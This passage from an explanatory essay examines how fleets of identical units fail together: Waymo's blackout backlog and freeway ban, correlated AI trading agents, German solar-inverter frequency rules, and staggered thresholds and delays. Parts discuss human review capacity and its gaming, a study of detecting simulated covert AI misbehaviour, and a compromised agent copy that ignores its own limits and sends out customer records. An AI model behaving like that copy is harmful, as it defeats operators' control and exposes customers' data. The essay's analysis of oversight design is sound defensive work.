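|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | Requests for approval or advice | Answers per minute | Copies wait and hold up customers, or act without approval |
| Service capacity | Requests to a database or payment system | Requests per second | Requests fail and copies resend them |
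| Market liquidity | Orders to sell | New buying orders per minute | The price falls |
| Road space | Stationary cars | Cars restarted or towed per hour | Other traffic waits, including ambulances |

The answers give a rough estimate of the reserve:

reserve = handling rate × longest harmless wait

If reviewers answer 100 requests a minute and a copy can wait two minutes without doing harm, the reserve is 200 simultaneous requests. The reviewers' rate is fairly easy to measure. How long a copy can safely wait takes more thought, because it depends on whether the copy is holding up something like a marketing email, which can wait until morning, or a car in a traffic lane.

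### A thousand requests and fifty reviewers

Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent ask for help at the same moment, and 50 reviewers each take 30 seconds per request. The team clears 100 requests a minute, so the last copy waits ten minutes.

On an ordinary day this team would look too large. If each copy asks for help once an hour, about 17 requests arrive per minute and only about eight of the 50 reviewers are busy. An operator who plans from the average workload might cut the team.

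Doubling the fleet doubles the longest wait and nearly quadruples the copies' total waiting time, because twice as many copies wait about twice as long.

| Copies asking at once | Reviewers | Longest wait | Average wait | Total waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 10 minutes | 5.25 minutes | 88 hours |
| 2,000 | 50 | 20 minutes | 10.25 minutes | 342 hours |
| 2,000 | 100 | 10 minutes | 5.25 minutes | 175 hours |

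The queue may never clear if copies keep coming back with new requests. Suppose each copy works for five minutes after getting an answer before asking again. The 50 reviewers can then keep up with about 550 copies. In a fleet of 1,000, about 500 copies are waiting at any moment, and each waits five minutes. In a fleet of 2,000, about 1,500 are waiting, and each waits 15 minutes. Each copy added beyond the limit makes the queue one longer, and the fleet as a whole gets no more work done.

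Reviewers can also shorten the queue by checking less carefully. If they spend 10 seconds on each request instead of 30, the longest wait falls to 3 minutes 20 seconds, and the team looks efficient in the logs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a fleet can increase its output until reviewers skim, queues stall or teams weaken the check. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer, tracking how long requests have waited and how long reviewers spend on each one, and inserting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system should add reviewers, slow down or pause low-priority agents, though slowing and pausing help only if agents do no harm while they wait.

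Another option is to send people fewer requests. Reid and colleagues would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that, in one experiment, sending people only selected cases improved detection by about 15% over reviewing everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The experiment used simulated covert misbehaviour, so the gain may differ in ordinary review work.

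### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, ran into this problem on 20 December 2025. A fire at a San Francisco substation cut power at 1:09 p.m., and the outage peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

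Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can safely proceed, and waits for the answer. The worker advises the car but doesn't drive it. Waymo's first full account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

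Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or calling them back to the depot.

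During those 11 hours the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. Some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion or erratic drivers. Waymo's filing gives neither the number of requests nor the number of remote workers, so an outsider can't calculate the handling rate from it. It also doesn't explain why the surge came two hours after the power cut peaked. Nightfall and evening demand for rides are possible reasons.

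SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, so ending new rides did not quickly clear the streets. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another car fully blocked a street near a working fire and held up a fire crew. A citywide count of cars is a poor measure of road space because a single car in the wrong lane can stop a fire engine, while hundreds parked at the kerb may do no harm.

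The blackout delayed help for Waymo's stranded cars, and dispatchers trying to have those cars moved also had to wait on the company's telephone line for emergency services. They called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent 2 hours 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold, while handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the same line, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response.

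SFMTA believes its records miss many incidents, because staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. It also finds it hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. How much of the congestion Waymo caused is therefore unknown.

### Criticism and changes

Outside experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and their remote workers. Most cars eventually drove on, which fits somewhat better with Waymo's account of a backlog, though both problems may have occurred.

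Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. Pictures showed robotaxis blocking one another, so staff might have had to free certain cars first. Smith thought this would be difficult for a company that treats each car as independent. Mission Local (2025) reported groups of up to five stalled Waymos at corners across the city.

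Waymo called the blackout a unique challenge. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, disagreed and told Axios that "California loses power all the time." Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that she also saw a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Germany's 50.2 Hz rule was also a precaution that suited a small fleet, and both rules stayed in force as the fleets grew.

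By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic signals, so that staff can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which makes cars there send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but it removes some human checks when the streets are most disorderly. It also creates a new shared trigger, because a wrong or missing mark would affect every car in the region.

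SFMTA wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety issue that required new rules. The city has the better argument on planning, because a plan tested with 1,000 cars may not work with 5,000.

### Three cars in one closure

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways.

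The DMV cited repeated entries into construction zones, including similar incidents in May. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV still saw a hazard after corrective measures. Waymo said that the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That is hard to reconcile with Waymo's own recall report from June, which listed more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

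The repeated errors suggest that the cars share a weakness in recognizing closures, but the published facts don't establish why three of them entered this one. Each car may have misjudged the signs independently, the second and third may have followed the first, or all three may have relied on the same outdated map. The reports also don't include how many other Waymo cars handled the closure correctly, and without that number nobody can estimate how strongly the cars' errors are correlated. The highway patrol incident adds little evidence because it involved one car in a different situation.

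Fleet size also matters less here than it did in the blackout, because even one car among road workers is dangerous, so the reserve is effectively zero. The DMV didn't need proof of a shared cause to restrict every car, just as AEMO treated nine wind farms as one before it knew why they had tripped.

A shared design can also force the whole fleet to withdraw at once. Waymo paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin too, although the DMV has no authority there. Its passengers could still ride on ordinary streets, but a business that relies on one agent for an essential task may have no alternative.

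### When caution stops being safe

Stopping is usually safe for one self-driving car that can't determine what to do, because other traffic can go around it and a remote worker is free to help. But cars share the road space and the remote workers' time, and if enough cars stop at once, they use up both. Similarly, an AI agent that passes a doubtful insurance claim to a person is acting sensibly, but if 10,000 agents do so in the same minute, urgent claims may go unread for hours.

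Copies should sometimes wait instead of carrying on. The cars that entered the closure on Highway 101, for example, should have stayed out. An operator has to compare the harm from waiting with the harm from acting without help. Suppose a reviewer would prevent a mistake in one of every 200 requests. If the 1,000 copies in the earlier example act without waiting, they make about five mistakes, and if they wait, they lose 88 hours in total. That delay is probably worse than five wrong refunds of $20, but not worse than five wrong prescriptions.

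A better fallback puts less load on the resources the copies share. A car can pull over before asking for help, and an agent can save an order as a draft and start another task. These fallbacks also have limits, because kerb space can run out and drafts can expire.

Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard definition of a safe stopping state should include a minimum requirement. A car that stops in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably still depends on a person and should receive a lower automation rating. The same test applies to AI agents. If a copy's safe state needs prompt human attention, the operator should count that person's time as part of the reserve.

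### How much selling a market can absorb

Selling a risky asset is also cautious for one trader but can do harm when many do it at once. Their sales can exceed the market's liquidity, which is the amount that traders can buy or sell without moving the price much. Suppose buyers have placed orders for 50,000 shares within 1% of the current price, and new orders for 10,000 shares arrive each minute. If 1,000 copies of an agent each sell 100 shares at once, they use up all the existing orders and the price falls by more than 1%. The market could absorb the same sales if they were spread over five minutes. This estimate is optimistic, because buyers may withdraw their orders when the price starts to fall.

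The size of each trade matters as much as the number of copies. In the simulated market in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, some models traded more than others for the same gap between the price and their estimate of an asset's value. This difference accounted for how the models ranked in keeping the price close to its true value.

Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in the speech *Agents of change* that agents buying or selling in similar ways in response to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress". Possible safeguards include limits that would slow or stop trading across a whole market. Breeden also considered it unrealistic to have a person check every action an agent takes.

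The warning concerns a future risk. Breeden said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) on a simulation, announced in June in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). It will compare portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with others that use language models, and look for conditions that make decisions more or less correlated.

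An experiment at the US Federal Reserve seems to point the other way. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 laboratory study of 32 finance professionals, using four language models in place of the people. Each trader in turn could buy or sell an asset worth either 0 or 100, or do nothing. Traders could see the earlier trades, and each had a private signal that was correct 70% of the time. A trader who ignored their own signal to follow the others was herding.

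The models followed their own signals in 61 to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51% for the professionals. They disregarded their signals and traded on others' actions in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people, and when they did, they tended to trade against the majority. After Hansen and Lee told the models when following others would be profitable, the models sometimes did so but remained reluctant. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

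These results don't contradict the Bank's warning, because copies can act alike without imitating one another. Hansen and Lee explicitly exclude the risk of many firms using the same model. Agents that follow their own information offer little protection when they all have the same information. Suppose 1,000 copies each trade one share on a separate signal that is correct 70% of the time. About 700 trade in the right direction and 300 in the wrong one, a net 400 shares in the right direction. If all the copies read the same signal instead, the average is still 400, but 30% of the time all 1,000 copies trade in the wrong direction.

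In one of Hansen and Lee's variations, the models did well when green marked a good signal and red a bad one, but very few of their decisions were rational when the colours were swapped, even though the instructions explained what the colours meant. A misleading label on a shared data feed might therefore trigger errors in many copies at once.

Other research finds strong correlation. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), one study found that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. If that figure compares the variance of their average forecast, it implies a correlation of about 0.7. The paper also uses measured decisions by language models in a simulated market to find how many correlated agents it takes to cause a crash. This is similar to ENTSO-E's search for the amount of solar power that can safely disconnect.

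Nobody has yet settled which behaviour would dominate in a real market. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, found no study that applied standard herding measures to live agent trading or recorded coordination between firms. A firm can limit how much its own copies sell in a minute, but it can't tell how much of the market's liquidity its competitors' copies will use up when they react to the same news.

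## Replacing an abrupt switch with a gradual response

When a fleet acting together would exceed the reserve, its operator can make the units differ from one another or make each one react less. Germany chose the second remedy for new solar inverters. Under its rule, which has no random element, the inverters still share one threshold, 50.2 Hz, but above it they reduce their output gradually instead of disconnecting.

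### A reduction of 40% per hertz

The standard VDE-AR-N 4105, published by Germany's electrotechnical association VDE, sets the rule for generators on the low-voltage network. An inverter records its output when the frequency passes 50.2 Hz and then follows a straight line:

reduction = 0.4 × (output at 50.2 Hz) × (frequency in Hz − 50.2)

Engineers call this slope a 5% droop because a 5% change in frequency (2.5 Hz on a 50 Hz grid) would correspond to the inverter's whole output.

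The current edition has applied since 1 March 2026, with a 12-month transition period, according to *Änderungen der technischen Anschlussregeln* (2026), a presentation for electricians. In *Anlagen nach VDE-AR-N 4105:2026-03*, Ledwon and Fernandez Schmidt (2026) report that the 5% droop is fixed for the smallest units, up to 800 volt-amperes. For larger solar inverters, the public draft of this edition, VDE's *Anschluss und Betrieb von Erzeugungsanlagen am Niederspannungsnetz* (2024), sets a factory default of 5% and allows values from 2 to 12%.

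For inverters that together deliver 9 GW, the old and new rules compare as follows:

| Frequency | Withdrawn under the old switch | Withdrawn under the gradual rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50.2 Hz | 9 GW | 0 GW |
| 50.3 Hz | 9 GW | 0.36 GW |
| 50.4 Hz | 9 GW | 0.72 GW |
| 50.8 Hz | 9 GW | 2.16 GW |
| 51.5 Hz | 9 GW | 4.68 GW |

At 50.4 Hz the fleet withdraws 0.4 × 9 × 0.2 = 0.72 GW, about a quarter of Europe's 3 GW reserve.

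The gradual response also adjusts to the size of the surplus. The frequency rises only while there is a surplus, and each further rise reduces that surplus. If 0.72 GW is left after the other reserves have acted, the frequency settles at 50.4 Hz. The old switch removed 9 GW of generation whether the surplus was 0.7 GW or 7 GW.

However, a gradual response leaves the frequency too high until slower reserves bring it back, and it may be too weak. During the grid split of January 2021, south-eastern Europe had a surplus of about 6 GW but only 1 GW of solar output. At 50.3 Hz, the gradual rule would have reduced that solar output by just 40 MW.

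Even so, nearly all European countries now require this kind of reduction from all solar systems, according to IEA PVPS's *Provision of frequency related services from PV systems* (2024). The German solar association BSW and the grid researcher Bernd Engel defend the rule in pv Europe's *Fact check*, which reports that it has helped to stabilize the frequency in real events. The article doesn't identify those events or give measurements, so the arithmetic is a better reason to trust the rule.

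### Waiting before a drastic step

A gradual response can start on weak evidence because a mistake does little harm. Suppose a short circuit makes an inverter read 51.2 Hz for a twentieth of a second. Under the gradual rule, the inverter lowers its output by at most 40% and then raises it again, whereas under the old rule it could disconnect and stay off after the reading had returned to normal.

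A controller should have better evidence before it disconnects. NERC reports that after the Blue Cut fire, the manufacturer whose inverters had reacted to a false reading agreed to make them wait five seconds to confirm a low frequency, or two seconds to confirm a high one, before disconnecting. Every short circuit that day ended within 0.06 seconds, so a false reading of this kind should disappear long before either delay ends.

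Germany has lengthened its delays too. Inverters now wait two seconds instead of a tenth of a second before they disconnect at 47.5 Hz, and five seconds at 51.5 Hz, according to Ledwon and Fernandez Schmidt. At 52.6 Hz, a more extreme reading, they have less time to check and must still disconnect within 0.2 seconds.

A confirmation delay only filters out false or brief readings. If the frequency really stays above 51.5 Hz for five seconds, the whole fleet disconnects together when the delay ends.

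### Returning at a lower value

Inverters that disconnect and reconnect at the same frequency can switch off and on repeatedly. Losing 9 GW pushes the frequency below 50.2 Hz, the inverters reconnect, and the frequency rises until they disconnect again. A lower reconnection threshold helps to prevent this, as it does in a thermostat. *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), the English slides on Germany's retrofit study, proposes reconnection at 50.05 Hz after 60 seconds.

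Inverters that have switched off also have to return slowly, because the gap of 0.15 Hz would not be enough by itself. When the continental grid lost about 2 GW of load in July 2012, the frequency moved by 0.08 Hz, so a sudden change of roughly 4 GW could cross the whole gap. According to pv Europe, the inverters wait for at least one minute of stable conditions and then add 10% of their rated power per minute. For 9 GW of rated power, that is 0.9 GW a minute.

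Inverters that have only reduced their output raise it again along the same line as the frequency falls. If sunlight has increased in the meantime, they could deliver more power than before. VDE's draft limits this extra increase to 10% of maximum power per minute until the frequency has stayed within 0.1 Hz of 50 Hz for ten consecutive minutes.

The drawback of a long wait is that the grid has to do without the inverters' power. The Californian manufacturer agreed to a restart delay of 150 seconds, about half the usual five minutes.

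### How identical gradual responses can still fail

A gradual response can make the frequency swing if it is too strong for the delay in its measurements. Suppose a surplus would push the frequency 0.4 Hz above the threshold if no inverter reacted, and each reaction is based on the previous reading. The fleet's gain, g, is the number of hertz by which it lowers the frequency for each hertz of excess it reads. Then:

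next excess = 0.4 − g × (previous excess)

When the previous excess is below zero, the inverters don't react.

| Reading | Excess with g = 0.75 | Excess with g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 Hz | 0.40 Hz |
| 2 | 0.10 Hz | −0.20 Hz |
| 3 | 0.33 Hz | 0.40 Hz |
| 4 | 0.16 Hz | −0.20 Hz |
| 5 | 0.28 Hz | 0.40 Hz |

With a gain of 0.75 the excess settles at about 0.23 Hz. With 1.5 it never settles, and the fleet behaves much like the old switch. Doubling the number of inverters doubles the gain, so a growing fleet can move from the first case to the second without anyone changing a setting. (A real grid has inertia, which smooths the swings, so the limit isn't exactly 1.)

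The German slope is mild, but batteries may use much steeper ones. Below 49.8 Hz, VDE's draft sets their default at 125% of rated power per hertz and permits up to 1,000%. At the steepest setting, an idle battery reaches full power within a tenth of a hertz, which is almost as abrupt as a switch. The draft therefore requires solar inverters and batteries to remain stable in a hypothetical island network, without the rest of the grid to steady them.

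Inverter response speed seems to be less of an obstacle than it was. In *Lab-based Implementation and Verification of new LFSM requirements*, Winter, Schulz and colleagues measured one inverter's initial delay at about 0.01 seconds and its rise time at up to 0.32 seconds. The older rule allowed two seconds for each. With new settings, the inverter also met the stricter requirements in three repeated runs. These results are good evidence about the hardware, but a test of one inverter can't show how a million interact.

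Oscillation is a greater concern for a faster function called synthetic inertia, which responds to how quickly the frequency changes. IEA PVPS cites a conjecture that large amounts of it could cause oscillations, because each inverter has to measure the frequency before it can act. Filtering out noise makes the measurement more reliable but adds delay. In an Austrian project, a battery system with this function also reacted to a recording of old grid oscillations that it should have ignored. Less sensitive settings might have prevented this, but they would weaken the response in a real emergency. Because a long confirmation delay can destabilize a proportional response, it is better suited to a disconnection.

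A response in the wrong direction is worse, because each reaction enlarges the signal that caused it. In the equation above, a gain of −0.5 doubles the excess from 0.4 to 0.8 Hz, and at a gain of −1 or beyond, the excess grows without limit. Spain's plants with a fixed power factor had this fault, since cutting their output raised an already high voltage. VDE describes a similar fault in generators that control their power too quickly. When demand jumps, such a generator briefly delivers more than its target, and its controller cuts the output back, which worsens the shortage. VDE recommends slowing this control to a time constant of at least ten seconds.

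The gradual response also makes it harder to detect an island, the danger that the old switch guarded against. If an isolated street has too much solar power, its frequency rises and the inverters reduce their output, possibly until supply matches the street's demand. The island can then keep running within the permitted range. VDE's draft requires inverters to search for islands actively and to pass the detection test with the gradual response switched on. According to the draft, however, the type of load used in the test makes islands easier to detect than on real local networks, and a better test is in development. Detection may take up to nine seconds in total when a voltage disturbance comes first, compared with two seconds otherwise.

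### Slowing down AI agents before stopping them

An AI agent has no built-in equivalent of an inverter's adjustable output, but its operator can often add one. Suppose 10,000 copies each place one order a minute, and a rule stops them when more than 10% of their stock queries fail. A gradual rule could instead cut the pace by 2% for every percentage point above 10%. At a failure rate of 15%, the fleet would still place 9,000 orders a minute. This rule should be in the software around the model, where the operator can read and test it. An instruction to "slow down if there are problems" leaves the model to decide how much to slow down at each failure rate.

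A slower pace doesn't help much if each action is risky, so the operator can also narrow the copies' permissions. A copy with doubtful price data could keep answering questions but save its orders as drafts, or approve only small refunds. These limits come in steps, and each step is a new shared trigger for all the copies. If staff and other systems can handle an extra 3,000 orders a minute at short notice, this fleet can safely use four steps that each hand over 2,500 orders a minute. If the fleet doubles, each step hands over 5,000 and is no longer safe.

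A copy should check a second, different source before it stops completely. Querying the same faulty database again may only repeat the error. The second source needs enough capacity, because 10,000 copies may query it at once. One monitoring program could check for all of them, but an error in it would affect every copy.

The confirmation delay should be longer than false readings usually last and shorter than the time in which the copies could do serious harm. Logs of past outages can help estimate how long false readings last. If no delay meets both conditions, the copies can take a small, reversible step immediately and postpone the full stop. They should return to full pace gradually, starting only after the failure rate has stayed below the level that triggered the response, perhaps at 5% for ten minutes.

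The weaknesses of gradual responses also carry over to fleets of agents. If the failure rate updates only once a minute, all the copies may repeatedly slow down and speed up together. If waiting customers resend their questions, a slower fleet gets a longer queue and slows down further. The operator can look for both effects by repeating the test at several fleet sizes, including the size planned for next year.

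Like an inverter that keeps running in an island cut off from the grid, a copy that copes well with missing data may work for hours from saved prices after losing contact with the live system. To detect the loss, it needs an active check, such as regularly fetching a value that the operator changes every minute. VDE's draft lets inverters that depend on a central voltage measurement run for one minute after the connection fails. They must then switch off or apply a limit based on voltage they measure themselves. Copies that lose contact could similarly switch to narrower permissions, so that a failed monitoring server doesn't stop the whole fleet.

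### When to stop at once

A gradual response depends on the copies obeying the limit and on most of their remaining work being useful. Neither is a safe assumption if an attacker has taken over the model or its instructions. A compromised copy running at a third of its usual pace can still send out customer records, and nobody can retrieve them. It may also ignore a limit it is supposed to apply to itself.

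When a network operator wants to relieve an overloaded line, VDE's draft has plants change their output by 0.33 to 0.66% of maximum power per second, so a full reduction takes between two and a half and five minutes. For emergencies, every plant also needs an input that lets the network operator stop its output within five seconds. The operator can decide when to use it based on information about the wider network that a single inverter lacks. The equivalent for AI agents is for a person or a program separate from the model to withdraw the copies' access to accounts and tools.

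The choice between slowing down and stopping depends on how likely the alarm is to be true. Let L be the harm that slowed copies would do during the check if the alarm is true, and S the harm of a sudden stop if it is false. If p is the probability that the alarm is true, waiting has an expected cost of pL and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)S. Stopping at once is therefore better when p is greater than:

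S / (S + L)

This assumes that a true alarm leads to a stop in either case and that slowing down costs little. Some illustrative figures show how much the answer can vary:

| Alarm | Harm during the check (L) | Harm of a needless stop (S) | Stop at once if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock data may be wrong | €5,000 | €20,000 | 80% |
| Payments may be going to a wrong account | €180,000 | €20,000 | 10% |
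| An attacker may be copying customer records | €2 million | €20,000 | 1% |

The harm of a needless stop depends on whether a reserve can take over the fleet's work. If there is none and a sudden stop costs €200,000, the last threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. An operator that has arranged a reserve in advance can therefore justify stopping on much weaker evidence.

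## Spreading thresholds and randomizing delays

A unit can respond gradually only if it can adjust how much it does. Many older German inverters could only run or disconnect. Much of what an AI agent does is also all-or-nothing, such as cancelling an order or asking a person for help. A fleet of such units can still respond gradually if its units switch at different readings or different times.

Threshold spreading gives each unit a different fixed trigger value. Jitter is a random delay that each unit draws again at every event. With planned stages, the operator sorts the units into groups and decides the order in which the groups act. Threshold spreading matches the response to the size of the disturbance, because a small disturbance triggers only the most sensitive units. Jitter doesn't do this, because every unit eventually acts. Planned stages are useful when some units matter more and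 should stop last.

### Thirteen thresholds instead of one

Germany first used threshold spreading as a stopgap for new solar inverters. Schleswig-Holstein Netz's *Rahmenbedingungen für eine Übergangsregelung zur frequenzabhängigen Wirkleistungssteuerung von Photovoltaikanlagen am Niederspannungsnetz* (2011), a circular from a regional network operator to electricians, describes the transitional rule. An inverter could either follow the gradual curve or disconnect at one of 13 fixed values, spaced 0.1 Hz apart from 50.3 to 51.5 Hz. The rule expired at the end of 2011.

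A government ordinance then extended the method to inverters already in service. Under Bundesgesetzblatt's *Verordnung zum Erlass der Systemstabilitätsverordnung und zur Änderung der Anreizregulierungsverordnung* (2012), network operators had to program a gradual curve if they could do so without replacing the inverter. Otherwise, they set low-voltage inverters to one of eight thresholds from 50.30 to 51.00 Hz. Inverters with finer settings received thresholds from 50.25 to 50.95 Hz, so that the two series together formed steps of 0.05 Hz. Plants on the medium-voltage network received thresholds from 51.05 to 51.50 Hz. *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* expected about two thirds of the low-voltage retrofit to use fixed thresholds as this fallback.

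The ordinance requires thresholds to be spread evenly over the capacity in each control zone, the area that one transmission operator manages. Spreading them evenly over the number of inverters could leave several large plants with the same threshold. An electrician can't know which thresholds other electricians have chosen, so someone has to assign the thresholds centrally. The transmission operators therefore published a list of inverters with the retrofit variant for each, according to *System Stability Regulation*, a page on their joint website.

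### How many switches imitate one gradual response

If a fleet of capacity C has its thresholds spread evenly over a range of width W, then:

withdrawn output = C × (rise above the start of the range) / W

If the thresholds for 9 GW of inverters are spread evenly from 50.2 to 51.5 Hz, the fleet withdraws 9 / 1.3 = 6.9 GW per hertz, or about 0.69 GW for each 0.1 Hz. If the grid has a surplus of 2 GW and no other reserves act, the frequency rises until the fleet has withdrawn 2 GW, at 50.49 Hz, which is 0.29 Hz above the start of the range. With a single threshold at 50.2 Hz, all 9 GW would disconnect, leaving a deficit of 7 GW.

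In practice, thresholds are set in steps. With 13 equal groups, three (2.08 GW) have disconnected by the time the frequency reaches 50.5 Hz, which leaves a deficit of only 0.08 GW. If the inverters respond quickly, the fleet overshoots by less than one group. Each group should therefore be much smaller than the reserve, so that it remains smaller as the fleet grows.

When inverters are slow to disconnect, more of them disconnect than necessary. If the frequency rises by 0.5 Hz a second and an inverter takes 0.2 seconds to disconnect, the frequency climbs another 0.1 Hz before the first group is off the grid. It then reaches the next group's threshold, and that group disconnects too.

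VDE's *Nachrüstung von Solarstromanlagen zur Lösung der 50,2-Hz-Problematik geplant* (2011), a press release on the German retrofit, promised that scattered thresholds would produce practically the same total behaviour as the gradual curve. That is true of the shape but not of the strength, as the same 9 GW shows:

| Frequency | Withdrawn with 13 thresholds, 50.3 to 51.5 Hz | Withdrawn with 8 thresholds, 50.3 to 51.0 Hz | Withdrawn under the gradual curve |
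|---|---|---|---|
| 50.3 Hz | 0.69 GW | 1.13 GW | 0.36 GW |
| 50.5 Hz | 2.08 GW | 3.38 GW | 1.08 GW |
| 51.0 Hz | 5.54 GW | 9 GW | 2.88 GW |
| 51.5 Hz | 9 GW | 9 GW | 4.68 GW |

The stronger response stops a rise in frequency sooner, but it leaves less solar power connected after a large disturbance.

The installed fleet may not follow the plan closely. Seifried, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Vermessung des frequenzabhängigen Verhaltens von Niederspannungsnetzen im Inselnetzbetrieb*, supplied three German low-voltage networks from a mobile generator, raised the frequency from 50 to 51.7 Hz and measured how much solar output was lost. In two networks, the result matched an estimate based on the public register of power plants. In the third, most of the solar output was still lost at 50.2 Hz. That network had only 12 systems, averaging about 10 kilowatts, so many of them may have been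 too small for the ordinance to apply. Three networks with 41 systems can't represent a country, but they show why an operator should measure a sample of units instead of relying on a list of intended settings.

### When each step makes the next more likely

Spreading the thresholds works when the frequency is too high, because each disconnection lowers the frequency and moves it away from the remaining thresholds. When the frequency is already too low, each disconnection pushes it closer to the next threshold. This happened in ENTSO-E's simulation of a 3 GW loss, which ended with customers cut off.

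A simple formula shows when a spread is wide enough to prevent this. Let k be the change in frequency, in hertz, that each gigawatt of imbalance causes once the reserves have acted. If a disturbance alone would take the frequency a certain distance into the range of thresholds, the losses it sets off increase that distance to:

final distance = initial distance / (1 − kC / W)

After a loss of about 2 GW in July 2012, the European grid frequency settled roughly 0.06 Hz from its starting value, so k was about 0.03 Hz per GW. With 9 GW spread over 1.3 Hz, kC / W is 0.21 and the distance grows by about a quarter. Spreading the same 9 GW over only 0.2 Hz raises kC / W to 1.35, so each loss causes a larger one until the whole fleet disconnects. This happens at any width below 0.27 Hz. A safe width would have to be greater than that, because the frequency dips further before it settles and moves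 more when demand is low.

The German ordinance avoids the problem by keeping every retrofitted inverter connected down to 47.5 Hz, well below the 49 Hz at which customer cutoffs begin, instead of spreading the lower thresholds. If units push the signal towards one another's thresholds, moving all the thresholds out of reach is safer than spreading them. Unplanned variation can also do harm, as it did in Spain.

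### Coming back at different times

Inverters that disconnect at different frequencies may still reconnect together and cause the repeated switching that Schleswig-Holstein Netz's circular calls a yo-yo effect. Under the ordinance, an inverter with its own threshold reconnects at least 30 seconds after the frequency has fallen back to that threshold. Groups of inverters that share a threshold therefore tend to reconnect in the reverse of the order in which they disconnected. But if every inverter in a group waits exactly 30 seconds, the group still reconnects all at once.

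ENTSO-E recommended that small and medium-sized plants reconnect only after the frequency has stayed between 49.9 and 50.1 Hz for 60 to 300 seconds. Each plant should then raise its output by at most 20% of its maximum power per minute. The largest plants must wait for the grid operator instead of reconnecting automatically.

Each transmission operator chooses one waiting time from that range, so all the plants in a country may start to return in the same second. The grid therefore relies on the limit on the increase, which keeps 9 GW from returning faster than 1.8 GW a minute. Jitter could slow the return to a similar rate. If each inverter drew its own delay between 60 and 300 seconds and then returned at full power, the 9 GW would come back at 2.25 GW a minute.

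In Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) normally require a car charger to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging, with a new delay chosen each time. The regulations count 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays as peak hours, so many owners and suppliers have a reason to start charging at 10 p.m. If 100,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts did so without a delay, demand would jump by 700 MW. With the delay, it grows by about 70 MW a minute, which gives power stations time to increase their output. The increase still reaches the full 700 MW after ten minutes, because charging lasts for hours.

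*Smart charge point regulations explained*, by the charger manufacturer myenergi, describes an exception to the rule for chargers that take part in demand response, in which a grid company or energy supplier pays to shift their consumption. A random delay would slow a response that the grid needs quickly. But the exception means that one faulty command could switch many chargers in the same second, so the company sending it needs its own limit.

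### Routers that fell into step

Timers can also synchronize without any outside event. In *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, Floyd and Jacobson (1994) studied this in routers, the devices that direct traffic on a computer network. In 1988 each router on their laboratory's network sent its neighbours an update every 120 seconds. Within hours of restarting after a failure, all the routers were sending their updates at the same time.

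In Floyd and Jacobson's model, routers synchronize because each one restarts its timer only after sending its update and processing any that arrive in the meantime. If a second router's timer expires while the first is busy, both have to process both updates, so they finish and restart their timers together. Each cycle now takes the pair slightly longer than it takes a single router, so the pair's timing shifts relative to the others until it overlaps with another router, which then joins the group.

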